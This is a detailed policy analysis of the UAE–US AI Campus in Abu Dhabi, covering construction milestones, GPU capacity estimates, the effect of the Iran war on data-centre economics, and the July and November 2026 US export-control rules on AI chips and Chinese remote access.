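On 8 December 2026 G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, announced that it had completed the first two buildings of the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. That was almost 19 months after the two presidents unveiled the project, and five months after the US government stopped requiring G42 to get a licence for each chip export.

### Five gigawatts, one gigawatt and 200 megawatts

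News reports give three sizes for the project. The whole campus is planned to have a capacity of 5 gigawatts. Inside it, G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt complex for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The first phase of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned campus. The US Department of Commerce announced the 1-gigawatt and 5-gigawatt figures together in May 2025, which made them easy to confuse. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion and lists Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank among the partners.

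*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres partly by satellite, expects Stargate UAE to be finished around January 2028. Epoch gives its size as 1.4 gigawatts. This differs from the official figure probably because Epoch includes cooling and other equipment, while the official figure counts only the power for the computers. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* supports this explanation by describing the first phase as 200 megawatts of "computing capacity".

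### What is running

The first phase had not opened when Khazna made its December announcement. Telecompaper reported that the two buildings were entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and network systems before customers rely on them. However, a photo caption in *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) called the first phase complete. The headline also said that the buildings would "generate" 200 megawatts, though they will consume that power.

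The UAE Embassy has published a much larger figure, 500 megawatts coming online at the campus in 2026. No other source supports it. The UAE's ambassador gave 200 megawatts in both May 2025 and May 2026, which matches the two finished buildings. Even with Khazna's new 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, a different emirate, the total is only the 300 megawatts reported in MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). The embassy's figure is probably a mistake or an abandoned target.

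In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase should start operating before the end of the year, which was still possible in early December. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100-megawatt site takes a year to go from its first running chips to full capacity. On that schedule, the first phase would not reach full capacity until the end of 2027.

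### How many chips the campus could use

At 350,000 to 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt, the first phase's 200 megawatts would power 70,000 GPUs if that figure covers the whole site, or 100,000 if it covers only the computers. The higher number seems realistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in December 2025 OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, the model before the GB300, on slightly more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity.

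| Stage | Announced power | Estimated GPUs | G42's 35,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 200 MW | 70,000 to 100,000 | 35% to 50% |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 350,000 to 500,000 | 7% to 10% |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 1.75 million to 2.5 million | 1.4% to 2% |

The shares double if Commerce was counting two-GPU modules. If the October 2025 licences for American companies covered about 57,000 GPUs, Washington had authorised roughly 92,000 for the UAE by late November, close to what the first phase could hold. Some of those chips were for other sites, such as Microsoft's. Still, the approvals look much less restrictive when compared with the first phase's capacity than with the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year, which could fill all of Stargate UAE in twelve months.

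### Whether the site or the licences set the pace

Between May and November 2025, G42 had no licences for its chips and no building at the campus to put them in. Faster approval would not have changed when the campus opened. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, and that OpenAI needed 13 months to power the first phase at Abilene, one of the fastest projects they studied. At that speed, the Abu Dhabi buildings would have been ready in June 2026. The licensing delay mattered more for existing data centres, including Microsoft's, which was running out of capacity.

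From November 2025, construction lagged behind US export approvals. G42 had permission for 35,000 chips, and the UAE had received a first batch by May 2026, but the campus buildings were unfinished. G42 may have installed the early chips elsewhere. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department removed the need for individual licences, but Khazna took another five months to complete the first phase.

Licences could have become the main obstacle later. G42's authorisation was adequate for 2026, but the other 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE would need 280,000 to 400,000 GPUs, at least eight times the number it covered. Without the July rule, G42 and its American partners would have needed much larger approvals by 2027 to avoid leaving new buildings empty.

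### Attacks on Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that hosted American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's state news agency said the military had targeted the Bahrain centre because it supported the US armed forces. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. Just Security reported that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

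In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war. Nobody has reported a strike on the campus itself, though the lack of an official report is weak evidence that none occurred. DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) cites the investigative group Bellingcat, which found signs that Emirati authorities had repeatedly played down the effects of drone strikes.

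The war also delayed deliveries of hardware because Iran and later the United States blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, DW reported. Fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which bring in construction materials. Developers also had to consider whether engineers would still move to the UAE and how much extra pay they would want for the danger.

By September, Emirati officials were reconsidering the design of the campus. Six people told Reuters about the review, and four of them said that the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread across a network of data centres around the country instead of concentrated on a single site of 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead with some added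 protection. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continually reviewed the details. Both accounts can be true, because the company could finish two buildings on schedule while officials redesigned the other 96 percent of the campus.

### What the war does to returns

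Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. They added its expected cash flows over 12 years of operation to an estimate of its value afterwards, discounting future sums at about 6 percent a year. They valued an American data centre at about $10 billion. Before the war, one in the UAE was worth 3.5 percent more by this measure, partly because it would take 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States.

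They then tested two versions of the war:

| | Before the war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added construction delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Increase in non-computing construction costs | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, per year | None | 0.5% of capital spending | 1% of capital spending |
| Value compared with a US data centre | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

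Most of the fall in the short-war case comes from the delay, which makes the owner wait longer for revenue and may leave money tied up in a building that earns nothing. In the model, opening an American data centre six months late costs $353 million, or about 3.5 percent of its value, and the paper reports similar results for other countries. The delay alone would therefore cancel the UAE's lead.

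The other two changes are smaller. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of capital spending and cost about the same everywhere, so raising the cost of the rest by 10 percent adds only 2 to 3 percent to the total. Stargate UAE's announced cost works out to $3 billion per 100 megawatts, so annual insurance at 0.5 percent of that would be $15 million per 100 megawatts.

The model is good evidence that war makes the UAE less attractive, but its ranking of the two countries is much less certain. The estimate of 22 months depends heavily on Epoch's forecast for Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, pointed out that nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. The Carnegie researchers report moderate to low confidence in their timelines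 outside the United States.

The American timeline also involves judgement. In Epoch's data, American projects took an average of 13 months with their own power supply and 25 months with a grid connection. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because they expected longer waits in future and thought the sample might favour fast projects. The adjustments are reasonable, but the original figures average 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE timeline even before the war.

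The model counts cash flows by whole years, which also affects the short-war result. As a result, a twelve-month delay costs $543 million, much less than twice the cost of a six-month delay. Using half of the twelve-month figure for the short war would put the UAE about 0.9 percent behind the United States instead of 1.7 percent. Revenue has a larger effect. Raising it by 5 percent increases a data centre's value by about 8.5 percent, enough to outweigh the short-war losses. The model assumes that customers pay the same prices in every country.

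Other assumptions may lead the researchers to underestimate the cost of the war. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to 5 percent of the amount covered, which is ten times the rate in their short-war case. An owner who fully insured a $3 billion data centre at that price would pay $150 million a year. The price may have been a temporary peak, and owners could insure less than the full value, but insurers were reducing the amount of cover they would sell.

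The three short-war changes also leave out the revenue an owner loses if a strike closes a working data centre. A full 100-megawatt site with new chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so six months offline would cost about $1.2 billion in sales. Opening six months late would cost less than a third of that in the model, because an owner waiting for a building can often postpone buying the chips. Amazon's long disruption shows that a long outage at a working site is a realistic risk.

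Khazna's progress is an early test of the assumed delay. If the first phase starts operating by mid-March 2027, it will have taken at most 22 months from its unveiling, despite the war. A Just Security article by a group that included two of the model's authors said that satellite images suggested construction was progressing, but that the war had almost certainly slowed it. A project with the president's backing may also get workers and materials that other developers cannot.

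### Electricity and customers

At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). This implies national demand of about 20 gigawatts, so the first phase would add only 1 percent and Stargate UAE 5 percent. Electricity is therefore more of a limit on the later stages than on the buildings Khazna has just finished. The government can order state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, so developers avoid the long waits for grid connections that are common in Europe. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that rapid expansion could cause power cuts if planners do not strengthen the grid in time.

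Finding customers for 5 gigawatts could be just as hard. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE alone will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. If he is right, most of the other 4 gigawatts will have to serve foreign customers. Abu Dhabi is well placed to reach users in Europe, Africa and the rest of the Middle East, but what happened to Amazon may deter the American cloud companies that might bring them. Just Security reported that the UAE's AI minister called the country's expansion measured and said it would not build "blindly" ahead of demand. This suggests that the government would expand to 5 gigawatts only if customers appear.

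Cost alone is unlikely to attract American companies to the UAE. GovAI found that building and running a 100-megawatt data centre costs about the same there as in the United States, where energy is cheaper. It suggested that the companies might be interested because of subsidies, the business an investment could bring them, or protection against delays at home.

### The UAE's case for continuing

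Emirati companies continued construction during the war. Besides the two campus buildings, Khazna was preparing to hand over the Ajman data centre in December 2026 and had begun mobilising for the next phase of the campus. Other developers are still planning projects. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reports that Centix Global AI had signed a framework agreement for its first project there, a much earlier stage than a finished building.

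Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told DW in June that the war had changed the political risk but not the fundamentals, since the UAE still had the energy, land and political will to build on a large scale. Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO thought the country had invested too much in its AI strategy to turn back, and expected lasting damage only if the conflict dragged on and the UAE failed to adapt. These arguments apply better to G42, whose owners have strategic reasons to accept a lower return, than to an American cloud company choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi.

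## The July 2026 rule: access without licences for named UAE recipients

On 10 July 2026, BIS stopped requiring individual licences for AI chips going to the UAE government, eight American companies operating in the country, G42, and G42's cloud unit, Core42. Eight months earlier, the Commerce Department had capped G42 at 35,000 chips. The July rule has no cap, but the permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. Commerce expects both to become American companies by then.

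### Who can receive chips without a licence

The rule moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to the favoured group A:5. BIS was not enforcing the chip licence requirement for exports to A:5 countries, so the move would normally have freed the whole country from it. In the Federal Register notice, BIS therefore kept a requirement for the UAE alone. For the most powerful chips, it did this by continuing to enforce the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, although it had told its officers in May 2025 to ignore that rule. BIS deleted the worldwide requirement in November 2026, but it described the countries it was adding then as "in addition to the current license requirements", so the requirement for the UAE presumably survives in the new text.

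The UAE became the only A:5 country to which AI chip exports require a licence by default. An exporter can ship without a licence only if the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the chips, and every end user are on an approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other controlled goods | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Wide access | None |
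| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Wide access | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No new access | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No new access | None |
| State-owned and other companies | Licence, unless Commerce adds them to the list | No new access, unless Commerce approves it | None |

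The "wide access" comes from a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission to send many controlled goods to close partners. It covers military items, some satellites, and equipment for desalination and civil nuclear power. The American companies can use it to import thermal imaging cameras to guard their data centres.

The approval for government agencies is broad. BIS named the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces but did not list the other agencies or restrict what they could do with the chips. Two years earlier, Microsoft's contract with G42 required G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries.

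The government's approval does not extend to state-owned companies or to contractors that work for government agencies. The telecoms company e&, for instance, still needs a licence to receive AI chips. The rule covers all subsidiaries of the American companies but only one of G42's, G42 Cloud Technology. It does not mention Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the Abu Dhabi campus. That should not matter if Khazna provides only the buildings and an approved company receives and runs the chips.

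The July 2026 rule, which *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* describes as 17 pages long, has one sentence about MGX, an investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. In that sentence, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" licence applications "involving" MGX, which could cover a data centre in which MGX is only an investor. The promise formally added little, since BIS had told its reviewers in 2023 to presume approval for most buyers in the UAE. It mattered more as a signal to the officials handling the applications, and because of MGX's dealings with the Trump family's cryptocurrency business.

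American companies outside the list of eight also need approval. One is the AI company Anthropic, whose models Microsoft offers from its Emirati data centres. Anthropic can presumably keep using Microsoft's servers, but it would need a licence or a place on the list to install its own.

The phrase "every end user" probably does not cover customers who rent chips over a network, because BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity remotely is not an export. Just Security's analysts also concluded that the July rule removed the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres. They would have had no reason to worry about this access if a single unapproved cloud customer made the exemption unavailable.

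### What the change saves

BIS estimated that exporters would submit about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which would save them 25 hours of work and $950 in total. The estimate covers all the goods affected, not just chips. Fifty applications are less than 0.2 percent of the 30,500 that BIS processed in 2025, so the rule will hardly shorten the wait for other applicants.

The value to G42 is much greater than $950, because officials no longer have to approve each batch. Until April 2027, Nvidia can ship to G42 as soon as it has the chips and G42 can pay for them. BIS did not mention the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, or G42's one-fifth share of it.

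A Just Security analysis says that companies like G42 could now buy "millions of AI chips". The law allows this, but a million GPUs would need about 2.9 gigawatts, at the usual estimate of 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is 200 megawatts. Even if G42 buys as fast as it can before April, construction will limit how many chips it can use.

### How other companies apply

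A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, which exporters ordinarily use to find out how the rules apply to them. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant and, if approved, start adding it to the list. The decision is supposed to rest on American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so.

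This procedure is faster than ordinary licensing, which allows 90 days, and it involves fewer people. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can contest an ordinary licence, have no formal role in deciding who joins the UAE list. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, must consult two other officials, but they cannot block a decision under the procedure. He had reportedly already demanded the final word on many licences, and the July rule formally gives it to him for the UAE list.

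It also makes each decision more important, because a licence covers a stated quantity of chips, while a place on the list can cover every future purchase. Decisions may take longer than the 30-day limit, since the rule sets no consequence for missing it and deadlines have done little to prevent long waits for ordinary licences.

BIS issued the rule with little outside review. Export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comment first. The notice also classed the change as "not significant", so it did not need formal White House review. Commerce had withdrawn its worldwide licensing proposal from that review in March. A future administration could reverse the July rule just as quickly.

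### The war and the other stated reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the upgrade mainly to the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner" of the United States and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026.

The war is a better explanation for the rule's timing than the defence partnership, which the United States granted in September 2024, before both the chip agreement and the dispute over licences. In the rule, BIS credited the UAE with "a key role" in the operation but did not describe what the UAE had done. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the announcement to the UAE's growing part in Washington's strategy towards Iran. According to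 TNW, the Wall Street Journal found that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began.

Military support is a good reason to relax controls on military goods. When the UAE left group D:4, American restrictions on helping its drone programmes ended, which is useful to a country under missile and drone attack. Military support is a much weaker reason to trust G42 with unlimited chips, since fighting alongside the United States does not show that a company's servers are safe from Chinese customers or hackers. The war also made it riskier to put expensive equipment in Emirati data centres.

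The rule's design suggests that BIS saw the difference. Entry to A:5 did not by itself make any chips available without a licence, and BIS decided separately who could receive them. It based that decision on the May 2025 agreement, saying the new access was "consistent with" it. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that it keeps its own export control officer in the country to help stop smuggling. Such an officer can check whether a shipment reached the right warehouse, but is less useful for finding out who is using a server over the internet.

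In its press release, BIS also said that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its commitments under the agreement, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The rule itself says only that access for the UAE would not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States, and it does not make any exporter's permission depend on Emirati spending.

That is a large change from 2025, when Lutnick could hold back the next batch of chips until he saw concrete plans. The UAE government and the American companies now keep their access whether or not the UAE invests. Commerce could remove them from the list, but that would be public and hostile, and much harder than leaving an application unanswered. The remaining pressure is on G42, which has to go back to the US government before April.

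### Whether G42 will become American

BIS stated the condition in two places, and the two versions do not quite match. Under a note to the approved list, the permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Elsewhere, BIS said that if the companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply through the advisory-opinion procedure to keep their status.

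The condition is therefore less strict than it sounds. If G42 remained Emirati, Lutnick could still approve it, and the company could apply for ordinary licences as it did before July. But selling the company to Americans would not automatically renew the permission, because BIS would still have to act. The expiry applies to new shipments. BIS did not order G42 to return or switch off chips it receives before the permission expires in April, so the company has a reason to take delivery of as many as it can by then.

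The rule does not define a "U.S. company". It describes the eight approved American firms as "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that a head office in the United States might be enough to qualify. According to Just Security, Emirati officials reportedly went further and promised that G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". G42 could meet the first standard by opening a head office in Texas while Sheikh Tahnoon kept control, or the second by selling most of its shares to Americans while still being run from Abu Dhabi.

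The company began looking for American investors almost immediately. *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, summarised a mid-July Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. By September, TNW, citing Bloomberg, wrote that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were also considering a new corporate vehicle in the United States. They had made no final decision, and a G42 representative declined to discuss confidential talks. No sale had become public by early December, with about four months left.

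G42 already has American minority shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Microsoft's president also sits on its board, but the Commerce Department evidently did not consider these ties enough.

A majority owner could significantly improve security if it controlled the staff, the server rooms and the choice of customers. Washington would then have the same leverage over G42 that it has over Microsoft, and would rely less on Emirati guarantees. But a group of financial investors might own 51 percent of the shares and leave the existing managers in charge. A new American holding company funded mainly with Emirati money could change even less. The data centres would remain in the UAE under any form of ownership.

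The purchase would also send American money to the UAE, whereas under the May agreement the UAE is supposed to invest in American infrastructure. If Americans bought existing G42 shares, their money would go to the company's owners in Abu Dhabi. If G42 sold new shares, it would receive the money itself and could spend some of it on data centres in the United States.

TNW argued that no operator could finance a project of several gigawatts on permission it had to keep earning. That is a serious problem for G42's own cloud business, but less so for the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft can receive chips there with no end date, and Commerce said in 2025 that the campus's capacity was for American cloud companies and other approved providers. If G42's permission lapsed, it could keep building and leasing data centres while its American tenants brought the chips. It would lose some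 of the profit and much of the independence it wanted from having its own chips.

### What Washington gave up

In early August, Just Security's analysts criticised the rule for giving G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology without the security conditions Commerce had imposed on earlier shipments. They also argued that the US government now had less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which would make it harder to protect model weights from theft.

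Licences can require inspections, reports and staff screening, but the July list of named UAE recipients contains no such requirements. It also doesn't mention G42's Regulated Technology Environment or the monitoring system that G42 had promised to pilot, although the State Department had tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance" only a few months earlier. The unpublished government agreement may still require some of these measures. If it does not, G42 can legally install new chips without them.

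However, G42's permission lasts only 270 days, so "near-unfettered" is too strong. During that time, G42 has to behave well enough to win an extension, and one serious violation could cost it much more than the profit from a forbidden customer. The deadline restrains the UAE government less, since the government has permanent access to chips and fewer commercial reasons to care.

In publicly defending the rule, the US government cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion but did not explain why a list would protect the chips as well as licences had. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's Core42, had set out to correct "inaccurate" commentary on the change. TNW reported that the UAE's foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, dismissed the idea that Gulf chip exports open a route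 to China. Both men had an obvious interest in rejecting the criticism. Jacob Helberg of the State Department had been more careful in February, when he told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

A better argument for the rule than the ones its supporters gave is that making American companies apply for a licence for each shipment delayed projects the government supported and took up the time of an office short of experts. By July 2026 the United States had spent more than a year negotiating over shipments that were small next to the data centres planned for the UAE. American companies were going to own most of the chips, and Washington had other ways to control those companies. This argument justifies approving the eight American companies, but it does not explain why G42 should have unlimited access before it becomes American.

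The critics also complained that the United States got too little in return. A Just Security analysis found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The UAE had promised the matching investments in 2025 and had already given its support in the war. Its only new promise was to sell control of G42, and Washington granted access before that sale took place.

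The United States may still have received something in return. The administration might have promised the upgrade earlier to secure help in the war, or received military cooperation that it could not disclose. Refusing a country that had just been attacked for siding with Washington would also have had drawbacks. But none of this would make G42's chips safer, so the public record supports the critics more than the government on this point.

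Other governments will want the same terms. Saudi Arabia remains in D:4, and Humain still needs licences. Exports to Israel were already exempt from the requirement, but Just Security's analysts expected Israel to seek similar treatment for other sensitive technology.

### The November rule on Chinese customers

Just Security's most specific warning was that Chinese companies could rent chips in the UAE, because licence conditions had been the main barrier to such rentals and approved recipients no longer needed licences. The government created a general barrier to them four months after the July rule.

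The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS released it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai. The rule also covers indirect access, and the Bureau of Industry and Security told data centres to check who owns or controls their customers.

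"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s.

| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
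| H100 | 15,824 | 758 |
| GB300 GPU, by 8-bit speed | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 GPU, by 4-bit speed | 60,000 | 200 |

BIS uses the highest result for each chip, so the legal limit for GB300-class GPUs is about 200. G42's first authorisation was 175 times that limit. Two hundred GPUs would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets and cost about $10.6 million at the estimated price of $53,000 each.

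A customer with 758 H100s could train a substantial model, but not one of the largest. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for 90 days, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, around a quarter of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The rule's threshold is therefore low enough to cover a customer before it can train a frontier model, unless the customer keeps its chips for several years.

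TPP measures computing speed, so the threshold applies regardless of how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company would exceed it by renting 1,000 GB300s for a weekend, but not by renting 150 for a year. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If the UAE spreads its planned campus around the country, the sites could still count as one.

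The accounts of the rule leave some doubt about whether several Chinese customers share one limit. Morrison Foerster refers to the computing a data centre provides to "companies", while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, refers to "an entity". A data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 150 GB300s each if every customer had its own limit, but only one of them if they shared a limit.

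If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator must also get a licence. Data centres that were already doing this when the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users.

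### Whether it binds G42 and the other approved recipients

The November requirement almost certainly applies to recipients on the UAE list. BIS placed it in part 744 of the export regulations, which covers dangerous uses and users, and had stated in the July rule that a place on the list "does not overcome" the licence requirements in that part. The November requirement also applies to data centres "wherever located", and BIS's summary of it includes no exemption for the UAE. The summary does include an exemption for American-owned companies, but from a separate new licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

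Suppose, for example, that Core42 buys 10,000 GB300s in January 2027 to serve Emirati ministries. It needs no licence because it is on the list. In March it decides to rent 500 of them to the Dubai branch of a Shenzhen company. Those 500 chips have a combined TPP of 30 million, so Core42 now needs a licence, even though Nvidia's original shipment was lawful. Renting out only 150, with a combined TPP of 9 million, would need no licence if Core42 had no other Chinese customers.

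The company from Shenzhen would need a licence to own even one of the chips, under the 2023 requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security restated in May 2026. That requirement is also in part 744, so the July rule never allowed G42 to pass chips on to a Chinese company.

| Control on chips in the UAE | Individual licences | July rule alone | July and November rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Set by each licence | No limit for approved recipients | No limit for approved recipients |
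| Chinese company owns the chips | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese company rents the chips | Licence terms can forbid it | No general ban | Licence needed above 12 million TPP |
| Inspections and reports | Licence terms can require them | No requirement in the list | Operators must check their customers |

### How much of the objection remains

The November rule closes most of the legal gap that Just Security's analysts identified. For 132 days, from 10 July to 19 November, an approved Emirati company could apparently rent large numbers of newly imported chips to Chinese customers without breaking any general rule. The company's own customer checks were the main safeguard. The government may disagree that this was legal, since the rule contains what Morrison Foerster called "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier projects with Chinese customers.

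The new protection is stronger than the old licences in one respect, because it covers every data centre, not just those whose licences mentioned remote use. It also lets Washington put pressure on the UAE government. Commerce threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. For the UAE, that could mean losing its place in A:5.

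But the licences were sometimes stricter than the November rule. Microsoft's 2024 licence, for example, banned training models for anyone from an arms-embargoed country, apparently however little computing was involved. The November rule leaves room for small Chinese customers, and BIS will consider large ones case by case.

The government already takes this approach to some chips in China itself. According to Pillsbury's lawyers, BIS has reviewed sales there of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case since January 2026, provided that each chip has a TPP below 21,000. It approved up to 75,000 chips each for several Chinese companies. If those were H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, 75,000 of them would provide nearly 100 times the computing power that a Gulf data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence. A Chinese company would therefore have little reason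 to rent H200s in Abu Dhabi, but it might rent GB300s there, because they are too powerful for that policy.

Enforcement is the larger weakness. A Chinese company could evade the rule by hiring an intermediary in a third country and hiding who was paying. The data centre's operator is supposed to investigate who owns its customers, but it also earns money from renting to them. Under an individual licence, BIS could require regular reports and inspect the site to check that the operator was doing so. G42 no longer has to accept those terms to receive chips. The monitoring system that Helberg described to Congress could replace much of that oversight if G42 built it and gave American officials records that G42 could not alter, but the project remains voluntary.

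The rule also does little to prevent the theft of model weights. A hacker who copies a model from a server in Abu Dhabi can run it elsewhere without renting any chips there. Better data-centre security would help, and requiring it was one of the main things a licence could do.
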